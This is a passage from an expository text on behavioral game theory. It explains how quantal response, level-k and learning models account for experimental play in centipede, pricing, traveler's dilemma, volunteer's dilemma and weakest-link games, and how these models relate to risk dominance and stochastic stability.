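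Higher stakes encourage taking. According to EconPort's teaching page *The Centipede Game*, players took at the first move in 15% of McKelvey and Palfrey's high-payoff games. Goeree and colleagues report that first movers also took more often in an experiment by Parco, Rapoport and Stein with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, but most still passed.

The third move of the four-move game is a more serious problem for quantal response. Passing there earned 60 cents more on average, yet 64% of players took. In a regular QRE, players choose the better option more than half the time, so no amount of noise can produce both this rate and the rate at which last movers took. Risk aversion could explain the two rates, since passing at the third move is a gamble, but the utility function from the matching pennies games would need a risk-aversion parameter of about 0.6 instead of the 0.42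 to 0.44 estimated in those games. Alternatively, the players may have expected last movers to take more often than they did.

### Beliefs at positions nobody should reach

Sequential equilibrium has to specify what players believe at positions that equilibrium play never reaches, where Bayes' rule doesn't work because it would require dividing by zero. AQRE avoids this difficulty because every action has a positive probability, so play reaches every position some of the time and Bayes' rule always applies.

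This matters most when moves are hidden. In Selten's horse, player 3 can't see whether player 1 or player 2 handed over the move, but can use their noisy choice probabilities to work out how likely each is. As the noise vanishes, these beliefs approach those of a sequential equilibrium.

However, the noise is independent across decisions, like Selten's trembles, so a player's pass gives the opponent no information about how that player will choose next time. The main rival explanations all drop this assumption.

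### A few generous players

McKelvey and Palfrey's first explanation, in 1992, was that some players are altruists who always pass. A player who puts a weight of more than two ninths on the other player's money, and the rest on their own, prefers passing even when the other player is certain to take next. At exactly two ninths, taking 4 and leaving the other player 1 is worth the same as passing and getting 2 while the other player gets 8.

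A selfish player can gain by being mistaken for an altruist, just as an ordinary chain store can gain by being mistaken for one that likes to fight. Suppose 5% of players are altruists and nobody makes mistakes. At the third move, a selfish player 1 is willing to pass if the chance that player 2 is an altruist is at least one in seven. In equilibrium, selfish player 2s pass at the second move just often enough that exactly one in seven of the player 2s who pass is an altruist. Player 1 always passes at the first move, player 2 takes 65% of the time at the second, and players take 86% of the time at each of the last two. A 2% share of altruists would be enough to make passing worthwhile at the first move.

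This correctly predicts a rising pattern, but one that is too steep. McKelvey and Palfrey's model also allowed for errors in actions and in beliefs about how common altruists were, and it fitted the data well with about 5% altruists.

Mark Fey then joined them to test the idea in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996). The piles began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger one, so the total stayed the same. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game. Over half of the games still went beyond the first move, although subjects took much sooner than when the total grew. Of the models that Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey compared, a version of QRE fitted best.

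Altruism may still play a part when passing does make the total larger. As the table shows, assuming that 3 to 4% of players are altruists brings the logit model's first-move rates close to the observed ones. Without altruists, the model predicts that 24% of players take at the first move of the six-move game, but almost nobody did.

### Counting steps from the last move

Without assuming altruists or noise, level-k reasoning explains why players pass. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *Level-k analysis of experimental centipede games*, applied it to subjects' first games in earlier experiments. Suppose level-0 players take with probability one half at each move. In the four-move game, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to pass half the time, and so always passes. A level-1 player 2 passes at the second move and takes at the last. A level-2 player 1 expects this and takes at the third move,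 a level-3 player 2 takes at the second, and player 1 does not take at the first move until level 4.

This account fails if an opponent does something unexpected. For example, a level-5 player 2 is certain that player 1 will take at the first move, so if player 1 passes, player 2 has no belief that fits the pass.

*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) presents dynamic cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players start with the beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy model and revise their estimate of the opponent's level of reasoning after each move.

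Suppose a level-2 player 1 believes, as in the guessing game, that 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Half of level-0 players would take at the second move and no level-1 player would, so if player 2 passes, the chance that player 2 is at level 0 falls to 25%. The chance of another pass at the last move is then 12.5%, below the one in seven needed to make passing worthwhile, so the level-2 player takes. Someone who ignored the evidence from player 2's first pass would put the chance at 20% and pass.

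*Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) uses 16 centipede games designed so that the competing explanations predict different choices. Subjects played all 16 and learned no results until the end. The paper then estimates the models jointly to find what share of subjects followed each one. Level-k and QRE explained most of the departures from equilibrium, but for different people. Preferences such as altruism explained very little, as did the idea that selfish players pass because some opponents might be irrational. The estimated mixture also predicted behaviour in games left out of the fitting, so its fit was not just overfitting.

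### Chess players

Doubt about the opponent's rationality should matter less among chess players, who are used to looking ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game, and 69% took at the first move, including all of the Grandmasters. In a separate laboratory experiment, students paired with chess players were far more likely to reach the equilibrium than students paired with each other, about ten times as likely according to an earlier draft of the paper. The students' ability to reason backwards can't have depended on whom they faced, so their expectations about their opponents must have changed.

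Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the chess experiment at two American tournaments and found nearly the opposite. Only 3.9% of first movers took at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. First movers who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for those who took.

Levitt and colleagues also had the same players compete in a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. The players' concern for each other's winnings and their beliefs about each other's skill hardly matter in this game. In 57% of pairs, someone found the solution at the first opportunity. In a version where players could add 1 to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on, and someone found the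 solution at the first opportunity in only 13% of pairs.

Of the fifteen players who made no mistake in either race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. So an inability to reason backwards doesn't explain why people pass, and the centipede game is a poor test of that ability.

The two chess studies are hard to reconcile. Levitt and colleagues copied the earlier tournament design closely. Their players met the same opponent in all three games but didn't know this beforehand, and the order of the games didn't affect how they played the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing to draws or to split prize money. One Grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust a fellow player. This may explain why their subjects passed, but not why Palacios-Huerta and Volij's didn't.

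The two groups probably had different expectations of their opponents, though it is unclear why. Taking at once makes sense only if a player is at least 86% sure that the opponent would take next. If second movers in the earlier study had taken as often as first movers, 69% of the time, passing would have earned player 1 an average of $6.34 instead of $4. The Grandmasters who stopped must have expected their opponents to take more than 69% of the time, or misjudged them.

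### Choosing in advance

Experimenters often ask subjects for a complete plan instead of having them play move by move, because this collects choices at positions that play rarely reaches. Iriberri and colleagues did this. Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect the two methods to produce different behavior, since the plans and payoffs are the same. Of 29 earlier comparisons across many kinds of game, 16 found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results.

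Dynamic cognitive hierarchy does predict a difference. In the four-move game, each player has three plans: take at the first chance, take at the second, or never take. A level-0 player who picks a plan at random takes at the first chance one third of the time, instead of half the time as in live play, so a pass at the second move is weaker evidence against level 0. For the level-2 player 1 above, this raises the chance of another pass at the end from 12.5% to 15%, which is above the one-in-seven threshold for passing. That player would take at the third move in live play, but plans never to take when choosing in advance.

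Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. They first estimated the distribution of levels from a pilot with 16 people. For each of three types of six-move game, they then chose one set of payoffs where the theory predicted a large difference and one where it predicted a small difference. In the main study, 192 participants played all six games in three ways: move by move, by choosing one of four plans, or by stating a choice at every one of their moves, including moves that their own earlier choices ruled out. Choosing at random among these full lists is equivalent to tossing a coin at each move, so the theory predicts the same behaviour as in move-by-move play.

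Games ended later when people picked one of four plans. They ended at move 4.00 on average, compared with 3.86 for both other methods, where 7 means that nobody took. The difference was small but statistically significant, and every significant difference between the four-plan method and the others was in the predicted direction. The sizes did not match the predictions, though. The gap was no larger in the games chosen to produce a large difference than in the others. In one game, people also took significantly later with full lists than in live play, although the theory predicts no difference between those two methods.

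Standard equilibrium theory can't explain any of this, because every refinement predicts taking at the first move under all three methods. Altruism alone can't explain it either, since how much a player cares about the other's money shouldn't depend on when the player makes the choice.

AQRE can predict different behavior when players move in turn than when they plan in advance, for two reasons. First, noisy players are sensitive to how their options are listed, as with the identical buttons in matching pennies. Second, the expected loss from a mistake depends on when the player decides. Someone who plans in advance loses little on average by passing at the last move, because the game will probably never get there. Someone who has reached the last move faces the full loss, and so passes less often. Earlier players anticipate this and take sooner in live play.

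A hybrid that keeps the levels and changing beliefs of dynamic cognitive hierarchy but makes choices noisy fitted the combined data better than either theory alone, though AQRE did about as well as the hybrid when people gave full lists. The hybrid also explains which games showed the larger differences. When Hu and colleagues fitted it to the original pilot data, it predicted a stronger effect in two games where the effect was in fact stronger. They ran that check after seeing the results, so it needs repeating with payoffs chosen from the hybrid in advance.

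## Price competition and volunteering: when small errors move the average outcome

In the centipede game, one unreliable decision at the end changes the best choice at every earlier move. When players choose at the same time, one player's errors can change the best choices for the others, whose responses then change the best choice for the first. This feedback can move the average outcome far from the Nash equilibrium.

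In *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study of Imperfect Price Competition*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (2002) tested this with pairs of sellers who each chose a price from 60 to 160 cents. The lower-priced seller sells one unit. The higher-priced seller has to match the lower price, and the delay cuts its sales to a fraction α of a unit. Production costs nothing. If α is 0.8 and the sellers choose 90 and 100 cents, the first earns 90 cents and the second earns 0.8 × 90, or 72 cents.

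Suppose both sellers plan to charge 100. They share the sales, so each sells 0.9 units and earns 90. A seller who drops to 99 sells one unit and earns 99. Undercutting is profitable at every shared price above 60, and if price cuts can be arbitrarily small, this is true for every α below 1. When the prices differ, the seller with the higher price would gain by charging slightly less than the other. So the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60.

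The Nash equilibrium depends only on whether undercutting is profitable, while α affects how profitable it is. At a shared price of 100, dropping to 99 gains 9 cents when α is 0.8 and 39 cents when α is 0.2. Goeree and colleagues report that the average price in the experiment was 121 when α was 0.8 and about 68 when it was 0.2.

### How high prices support each other

With a continuous range of prices, the logit formula gives a probability density f(p):

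f(p) = exp(λπ(p)) / ∫ exp(λπ(x)) dx,

where the integral runs from 60 to 160. The expected payoff from a price p is

π(p) = p[1 − F(p)] + α ∫ x f(x) dx,

where F(p) is the chance that the rival charges less than p, and this integral runs from 60 to p. The first term covers a dearer rival and the second a cheaper one. In equilibrium, the density of rivals' prices in the second formula is the same as the density of choices in the first.

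If a seller raises its price slightly, its expected payoff changes at the rate

1 − F(p) − (1 − α) p f(p).

A seller that raises its price by one cent earns one cent more if its rival still charges more. But if the increase takes it past the rival's price, its income drops from p to αp. If all rivals charge exactly 100, any price above 100 causes that drop. If errors instead scatter rivals' prices evenly over the whole range, a one-cent increase from 100 gains 0.6 cents on average. The expected loss from passing the rival is 0.2 cents when α is 0.8 and 0.8 cents when α is 0.2. So when rivals' prices are scattered, the seller does better to raise its price above 100 if α is 0.8 and to lower it if α is 0.2.

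We can trace the feedback from the Nash equilibrium, with payoffs in cents and λ = 0.12. Suppose a seller is sure that the rival will charge 60. When α is 0.8, matching earns 54 and any higher price earns 48. Each higher price is then about half as likely as 60, and because there are 100 of them, the average response is about 110. When α is 0.2, each higher price earns 24 cents less than matching and is only 6% as likely as 60, but the 100 higher prices together still raise the average response to about 103.

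Errors therefore raise prices in both games at first. The next response is what separates them. This table shows average earnings against a rival who is equally likely to charge any price:

| Own price | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 89 | 67 | 80 |
| 133 | 50 | 92 |
| 160 | 22 | 88 |

When α is 0.8, a high price is a good reply to a rival who prices at random, and even the highest price reduces profit only a little. Logit responses to such a rival average 126, and the equilibrium average is 128. When α is 0.2, the responses average 93. When rivals charge about 93, still lower prices are worthwhile, so the equilibrium average is 78.

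The theory thus predicted 78 and 128, against observed averages of 68 and 121. The first prediction is less accurate, since it puts the average 18 cents above the minimum and the observed average was 8 cents above it. Still, the theory correctly predicts that α matters a great deal, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts that it doesn't matter at all. Capra and colleagues did not fit λ to these prices. They took it from an earlier experiment and used the logit model to design the new one. If they had fitted λ, matching a single average would have meant little, because the predicted price rises and then falls as λ grows, so some λ would match almost any average in a wide range.

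Anderson, Goeree and Holt give a general account of this feedback in *The logit equilibrium* (2002). Errors do not cancel out when the Nash equilibrium lies at the edge of the range, because players can err in only one direction. When payoffs depend on who chose the lower or higher number, mistakes that barely reduce each player's own payoff can shift everyone's behavior. In markets where the highest-priced sellers sell nothing, adding sellers can raise the predicted average price under the logit formula but lowers it under a version of Luce's rule.

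### The traveler's dilemma

The earlier experiment used a game that the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. An airline has lost two travelers' identical antiques and asks each traveler to write down a claim without consulting the other. It pays both the lower claim, plus a reward of R for whoever made it and minus a penalty of R for the other. If both would claim 200, either can claim 199 and get 199 + R instead of 200. The same reasoning applies at every lower claim, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed, whether R is 2 or 200.

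The lowest claim is not a dominant strategy, though. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* discusses a version with claims from 2 to 100, in which claiming 2 is best only if the other traveler claims 2 or 3.

In 1999, Monica Capra and colleagues had groups of about 10 to 12 subjects play ten rounds with changing partners, making claims from 80 to 200 cents. Holt describes the results in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. When R was 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 in the first round and approached 80 in the last four. They also approached 80 when R was 50. When R was 5 or 10, claims began about 100 cents above the equilibrium of 80 and rose slightly. When R was 20 or 25, they stayed between 100 and 150.

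Holt shows how noise produces the high claims when R is 10, using claims in ten-cent steps and a λ of 0.1 per penny. A player who is certain that the other will claim 80 earns 80 by matching and 70 by claiming anything more. This ten-cent loss is so small that the average logit response is 133. Against that distribution of claims, a claim of 80 earns about 88 on average and a claim of 180 earns about 124, so the next average response is 166. Repeating the calculation twice more raises the average to 178, close to what the subjects claimed. When R is 50, the same procedure leads back to 80.

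The researchers used data from the whole experiment to estimate the noise, 1/λ, at 8.3 cents, which gives the λ of 0.12 used for the pricing game. Estimates of λ often differ widely between experiments, but this one was easier to transfer than most because the two experiments had the same subject pool, the same method of matching players and a similar scale of payoffs.

Playing the equilibrium against people who don't lowers a player's earnings. Holt's online version of the game matches visitors with claims that law students made earlier, which averaged about 180. A Nobel laureate in economics who kept claiming about 130 earned roughly 25% less than the student who had faced the same opponents.

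### First prices and later ones

A level-1 seller, who expects the rival to choose at random, charges 160/(2 − α), or about 133 when α is 0.8 and 89 when it is 0.2. A level-2 seller undercuts that by about a cent, and each further level undercuts by about another cent. These predictions fit the first round reasonably well, especially when α was 0.2 and the average price was 88. But prices in that treatment then fell sharply, and sellers would have needed about 30 levels of reasoning to reach 60 one cent at a time. Level-k does not model what people learn from earlier rounds.

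Capra and colleagues therefore simulated learning as well. Each simulated seller starts by giving every price the same weight. After each round, the seller adds weight to the price the rival charged, lets the weight on the others fade, and makes a logit response to the resulting beliefs. The values of λ and the speed of fading came from the traveler's dilemma experiment. The simulations, with 12 sellers matched at random, produced the patterns later seen in the laboratory. Prices started high and stayed high when α was 0.8, and declined when it was 0.2.

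Such learning can stop at a quantal response equilibrium, because beliefs there already match what people do. The spread of choices helps keep play there. Holt noticed this in a class that played the traveler's dilemma with R at 10 cents. Students faced different claims and drew different conclusions, so claims never settled into a narrow band that someone could profitably undercut. After ten rounds, claims still ranged from 110 to 200.

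### Fairness and tacit collusion

Cooperation is a poor explanation for the high prices. Sellers in a real market might keep prices up because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut, but these subjects met a randomly chosen opponent every round. Collusion can also take a long time to develop. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which firms chose quantities and could see each other's profits. Behavior became very competitive within 50 periods and moved towards collusion only later. *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) found that claims in the traveler's dilemma depend strongly on the penalty even when people play only once.

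Concern for the other player is harder to rule out, but it would have to be very strong to keep prices high without noise. Suppose both sellers charge 120 and α is 0.8. Undercutting by a cent gains one seller 11 cents and takes 12.8 from the other, so a seller would refrain only if they valued the rival's money at 86% or more of their own. The figure is 98% when α is 0.2, and 67% in the traveler's dilemma with R at 5 cents. Few people care that much about an anonymous stranger, and noise made high prices profitable in the high-price treatments even without such concern.

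Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, separated the two motives by changing a player's own R and the opponent's R independently. When both changed at once, the change in the player's own R accounted for the whole effect on claims. This favors self-interest, since a player worried about hurting the other should also respond to the opponent's penalty. Raising the opponent's R did lower claims when the player's own R was low, but a selfish player might also claim less after realizing that the opponent now had more reason to undercut.

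Preferences still matter for some people. Baader and Vostroknutov (2017), in *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma*, found that economics students tended to favor the largest total payoff, while other students favored the player who would get least. Students who reasoned less well made choices further from equilibrium. Noisy choice also isn't the only explanation for the effect of the penalty. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* proposes a "cooperative equilibrium" in which claims fall as the penalty rises. In one-shot games with claims from 180 to 300, it predicts claims of 296 or 297 for a small penalty, and subjects averaged 295. For a large penalty it predicts 180, which about 80% of subjects chose. The pricing experiment has the advantage that its prediction was made before anyone collected the data.

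### When nobody volunteers

In the volunteer's dilemma, each of N players decides whether to volunteer, at a cost of 0.2. If at least one does, everyone gains 0.8, including the volunteers. If nobody does, nobody gains anything.

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player volunteers with probability p and is indifferent about doing so. Volunteering makes a difference only when none of the other N − 1 players volunteers, so

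0.8(1 − p)^(N−1) = 0.2.

The chance that none of the others volunteers must therefore be one quarter, whatever the size of the group. The chance that nobody volunteers is one quarter times the player's own chance of staying out, 1 − p. Each player volunteers less often in a larger group, so this chance rises from one sixteenth with two players towards one quarter, and by this reasoning someone in trouble is safer with two bystanders than with a hundred.

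Quantal response leads to the opposite conclusion for large groups. Whatever the group's size, volunteering lowers a player's expected payoff by at most 0.2, so a logit player volunteers with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(0.2λ)). When λ is 11, that is about 0.1. The probability that no one volunteers in a group of N players is then at most about 0.9^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds and estimated a single λ of 11.0 for all group sizes. In *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, James Bland re-estimated λ with different statistical methods and got 11.1. The QRE columns below use Bland's volunteer rates.

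| Group size | Volunteers, Nash | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Volunteers, QRE | Nobody volunteers, QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Noise pulls every volunteer rate towards one half. With three players the Nash rate is one half, so QRE gives the same answer for every λ. In larger groups, noise produces extra volunteers, and a few are enough to reverse the effect of group size on the chance that nobody volunteers. In the experiment, people volunteered less often in larger groups, as both theories predict. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell steadily between groups of three and groups of twelve, as QRE but not Nash equilibrium predicts.

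This test depends more on the amount of noise than the limiting argument suggests. If λ were 50, the chance that nobody volunteers would rise from 0.13 with three players to 0.18 with twelve, and would fall only in larger groups. The data favor QRE because the λ that fits the volunteer rates also correctly predicts whether failures become more or less common as groups grow. But that λ was estimated from the same data it is used to explain, unlike the λ in the pricing game.

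Error is probably not the only reason for the extra volunteers. Some subjects volunteered far more often than others, and the variance of their volunteer rates was about ten times what chance would produce if everyone had the same probability of volunteering. Goeree, Holt and Smith therefore added to the model a "warm glow", a satisfaction from volunteering that varies from person to person. The model then reproduced both the averages and the differences between people.

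*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia played only once, in groups of 3 to about 100 people. The benefit was 10 euros, and the cost of volunteering was 5 or 8 euros. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the Nash equilibrium, a group of about 100 has only a 50% chance of at least one volunteer at the lower cost and a 20% chance at the higher one.

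In the groups of about 100, 21% of players volunteered when it cost 5 euros and 18% when it cost 8 euros. In a group that large, somebody else is almost certain to volunteer, so a selfish player who volunteers just loses the cost. A λ that produces the 21% rate at 5 euros implies a rate of only about 11% at 8 euros. The comparison is rough because there was only one group of this size at each cost, but it suggests that many of these people volunteered for reasons that the selfish logit model leaves out.

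## The weakest-link game: mistakes and long-run stability

Some group tasks fail unless everybody does their part. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the example of a faculty meeting that can't start until the last member arrives. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait, so each member tries to arrive when the last of the others does.

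In the weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. Goeree and colleagues use a version in which each player chooses an effort of 1 or 2. Everyone gets V = 1 for each unit of the lowest effort, and pays C = 0.4 for each unit of their own. With two players, the payoffs are:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| **Low** | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |

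A player who switches to low when both choose high loses 0.6, and one who switches to high when both choose low loses 0.4. Both equilibria are therefore strict, and the same is true in a group of any size. Strict equilibria survive all small enough trembles, so both are perfect and proper, although one gives every player twice the payoff of the other.

Suppose each of the other N − 1 players works hard with probability p. Choosing high instead of low then changes a player's expected payoff by

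p^(N−1) − 0.4.

With two players, high effort is better if the chance p that the other player chooses it is above 0.4. With three, both of the others must choose it, so p² must be above 0.4 and p above 0.63. With 15, p must be above 0.94. If 15 people all mean to work hard but each slips 7% of the time, the chance that the other 14 all work hard is 36%, below the required 40%, so a careful player chooses low effort. High effort by everyone remains an equilibrium as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero, but it can break down if mistakes persist.

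Logit quantal response equilibrium also gives different outcomes for pairs and groups of three. Against people who choose at random, high effort earns 0.1 more than low effort in a pair and 0.15 less in a group of three. As precision rises from zero, the path of equilibria therefore leads to high effort in pairs and low effort in groups of three.

### Group size and the cost of effort

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment on this game in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 people chose efforts from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and learned the group's lowest effort after each round. A player earned 20 cents per unit of the lowest effort, paid 10 cents per unit of their own and received a fixed 60 cents. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Anyone who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

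According to Crawford, 31% of subjects chose 7 in the first round and 2% chose 1. By the last round, more than three quarters chose 1. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 96% ended up choosing 7. When the subjects played in pairs that changed every round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

Crawford attributes the collapse to subjects starting with different guesses about what the others will do. The lowest of 15 guesses is usually well below the average. Everyone then adjusts towards that minimum, and the next minimum is lower again. When Van Huyck and colleagues paid groups of nine according to the median effort instead, effort no longer drifted down, and each group settled at its initial median.

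In the 1990 experiment, a unit of effort cost half of what it could earn. In a pair, that makes high effort worthwhile when the other player is more than 50% likely to work hard, so the incentives favor neither the high-effort nor the low-effort equilibrium. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, varied this cost. Students were paired with a new partner in each of ten rounds, and each chose an effort from 110 to 170 cents. Each received the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own, where c, the cost per unit of effort, was 0.25 in some sessions and 0.75 in others.

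Any common effort is a Nash equilibrium at both costs, because the best response is always to match the other player's effort. So Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect effort to differ between them. But a player who goes one cent above the other's effort loses c cents, and one who goes one cent below loses 1 − c cents. It is therefore safer to err downwards when the cost is high and upwards when it is low.

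Efforts began near the middle of the range at both costs but had separated by the fifth round. Over the last three rounds, they averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. A logit model with a noise level of 7.4 cents, estimated from these rounds, gives averages of 154 and 126.

Goeree and Holt used the same noise level to predict games with three players. The predicted averages were 154 at a cost of 0.1 and 129 at a cost of 0.5. The high-cost session ended close to its prediction. The low-cost session went above its prediction, and everyone stayed at the top of the range after the seventh round. Each treatment had only one session of 12 people, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

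### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as a way of choosing between strict equilibria. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. It is also the equilibrium from which a player loses more by deviating unilaterally.

In the weakest-link game with a cost of 0.4, a player loses 0.6 by deviating from the high-effort equilibrium and 0.4 by deviating from the low-effort one, so high effort is risk dominant as well as better for both players. A cost of 0.6 reverses these losses. The high-effort equilibrium still gives each player more, 0.8 against 0.4, but the low-effort one is now risk dominant.

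Goeree and Holt extend the idea to larger groups with a potential function, a single function that changes by the amount any player gains or loses by switching effort. In this game it equals the lowest effort minus the total cost of everyone's effort. If each unit of effort costs c and all n players choose effort e, the function equals e(1 − nc), which is largest at the highest effort when nc is below 1 and at the lowest effort when nc is above 1. With c at 0.4, nc is 0.8 for two players and 1.2 for three. In the large groups of the 1990 experiments, it was about 7.

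### Counting the mistakes that overturn an equilibrium

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, derived risk dominance without assuming that players reason about risk. In their models, a population plays the same game repeatedly. Players usually choose a best response to what the others did in the last round, but occasionally make a mistake.

Suppose ten people each play the two-player game against all the others, with an effort cost of 0.6. High effort is the better choice if at least six of the other nine chose it in the last round. If everyone starts at high effort and three players choose low by mistake, all ten choose high in the next round. If four players make that mistake, the six who chose high see only five others at high effort and switch to low, while the four who slipped see six and switch to high. Only four players are then at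 high effort, so everyone chooses low in the following round.

When everyone starts at low effort, seven people have to choose high effort by mistake in the same round before the population moves to high effort. If only six do, each of them sees only five others at high effort and goes back to low.

If everyone slips independently with the same probability, these are the average waits before the population changes equilibrium:

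| Chance of a mistake | Leaving high effort | Leaving low effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 80 rounds | about 90,000 rounds |
| 1% | about 500,000 rounds | about 850 billion rounds |

At both error rates, the population spends more than 99.9% of its time at or near low effort. Without mistakes, it would stay forever at whichever equilibrium it reached first. Mistakes let it move from any state to any other, so the long-run share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began. A state is stochastically stable if that share stays above zero as the chance of a mistake goes to zero. In this game, the only stochastically stable state is the one in which everyone chooses low effort.

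At this cost, 40% of players in a large population have to make mistakes to overturn high effort, and 60% to overturn low effort. In every symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the equilibrium that is harder to overturn is the risk-dominant one.

Counting mistakes in the same way also explains why large groups do badly. When the cost of effort is again 0.4 and the population meets in random pairs, 60% of players must choose low effort by mistake to overturn high effort, while 40% choosing high effort by mistake can overturn low effort, so high effort is stochastically stable. In groups of three, 37% choosing low effort by mistake is enough to overturn high effort, and in groups of 15, only 6% is enough.

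### Error rates that depend on the situation

These counts assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996) question this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If a mistake is really an experiment, people have little reason to experiment when everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, but people stuck in the worse equilibrium might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

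If the chance of a mistake in the population of ten is 10% near low effort and 1% near high effort, the table gives a wait of about 500,000 rounds to leave high effort and 90,000 to leave low effort, so the population spends about 85% of its time at high effort. As both rates shrink toward zero, the outcome depends on how fast each one shrinks. If the rate is ε near low effort and ε^a near high effort, the probability of leaving low effort in a given round is roughly ε⁷ and the probability of leaving high effort is roughly ε^(4a). The share of time spent at high effort therefore approaches 100% if a is above 7/4. In large populations the threshold falls to 3/2.

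Bergin and Lipman's general theorem goes much further. For any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, some set of error rates, all shrinking to zero, leads the population to that outcome. Adding mistakes therefore rules out nothing unless the theorist also restricts how error rates vary between states. The original results still hold, with the same stochastically stable states, if the ratios between error rates in different states stay fixed as the rates shrink, for example if one rate is always ten times another.

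Trembling-hand perfection has the same weakness, as Bergin and Lipman point out, because an equilibrium needs to survive only one pattern of trembles. Myerson addressed this by making mistakes rarer the more a player loses from them. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull did something similar for populations in 1998, with players who can avoid mistakes by taking care, which requires effort. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, reports that this gives lower error rates in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the 1993 result. Kolstad argues that the result comes from assuming that players consider how much they would lose from a mistake when deciding how careful to be, rather than from the effort that care requires.

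The long-run outcome depends on when players are assumed to make mistakes. With an effort cost of 0.6, a player who makes a mistake loses 0.6 at the low-effort equilibrium and 0.4 at the high-effort one. In Van Damme and Weibull's model, players take more care when a mistake would lose them more, so they make fewer mistakes at low effort and the population ends up there. If players instead experiment when they are dissatisfied, as Bergin and Lipman allow, they take less care at low effort and the population may end up at high effort.

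Even if only payoffs can influence errors, equally likely mistakes and payoff-sensitive ones can favor different equilibria. In random groups of three with an effort cost of 0.3, high effort is worthwhile only if each of the others works hard with probability above 0.55, so equally likely mistakes favor low effort. Logit mistakes, which are rarer when they reduce the payoff more, favor high effort because group size times effort cost is 0.9, which is below 1. The two rules favor different equilibria for any effort cost between 1/4 and 1/3. Goeree and Holt's three-player costs of 0.1 and 0.5 lie outside this range, so their sessions can't distinguish between the rules.

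### How long is the long run?

A more practical objection is that the predicted outcome can take very long to appear. With one round a day and a 1% error rate, ten people who started at high effort would stay there for more than a thousand years, although the theory predicts low effort. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) notes that stochastic stability describes only long-run behavior that doesn't depend on initial conditions, and only as the noise goes to zero.

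Laboratory groups often violate both conditions. Crawford's estimates for the 1990 and 1991 experiments suggest that subjects were very uncertain about one another at first and that this uncertainty fell steadily to zero. Play then settled on an equilibrium that depended on the early rounds. On this view, the low efforts in large groups came from the first few rounds of adjustment, and the groups did not have time to move from one equilibrium to another.

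In 1993, Glenn Ellison replied to the objection about time by changing whom people play with. Suppose the players stand in a circle and each plays only with the two next to them, at an effort cost of 0.6. A player with one neighbor at low effort also chooses low effort, because having only half of their neighbors at high effort is too few to justify the cost. If two adjacent players choose low effort by mistake, both stay there in the next round, and the players on either side of them switch to it. Low effort then spreads around the whole circle. Two mistakes are enough whether the circle has ten people or ten million, so the wait for low effort to take over can be short.

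When error rates vary between states, counting the mistakes on each path is no longer enough. Norman's *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* extends Ellison's later work to this case by looking for the most probable path between states. Varying error rates can affect both which equilibrium is selected and how long selection takes.

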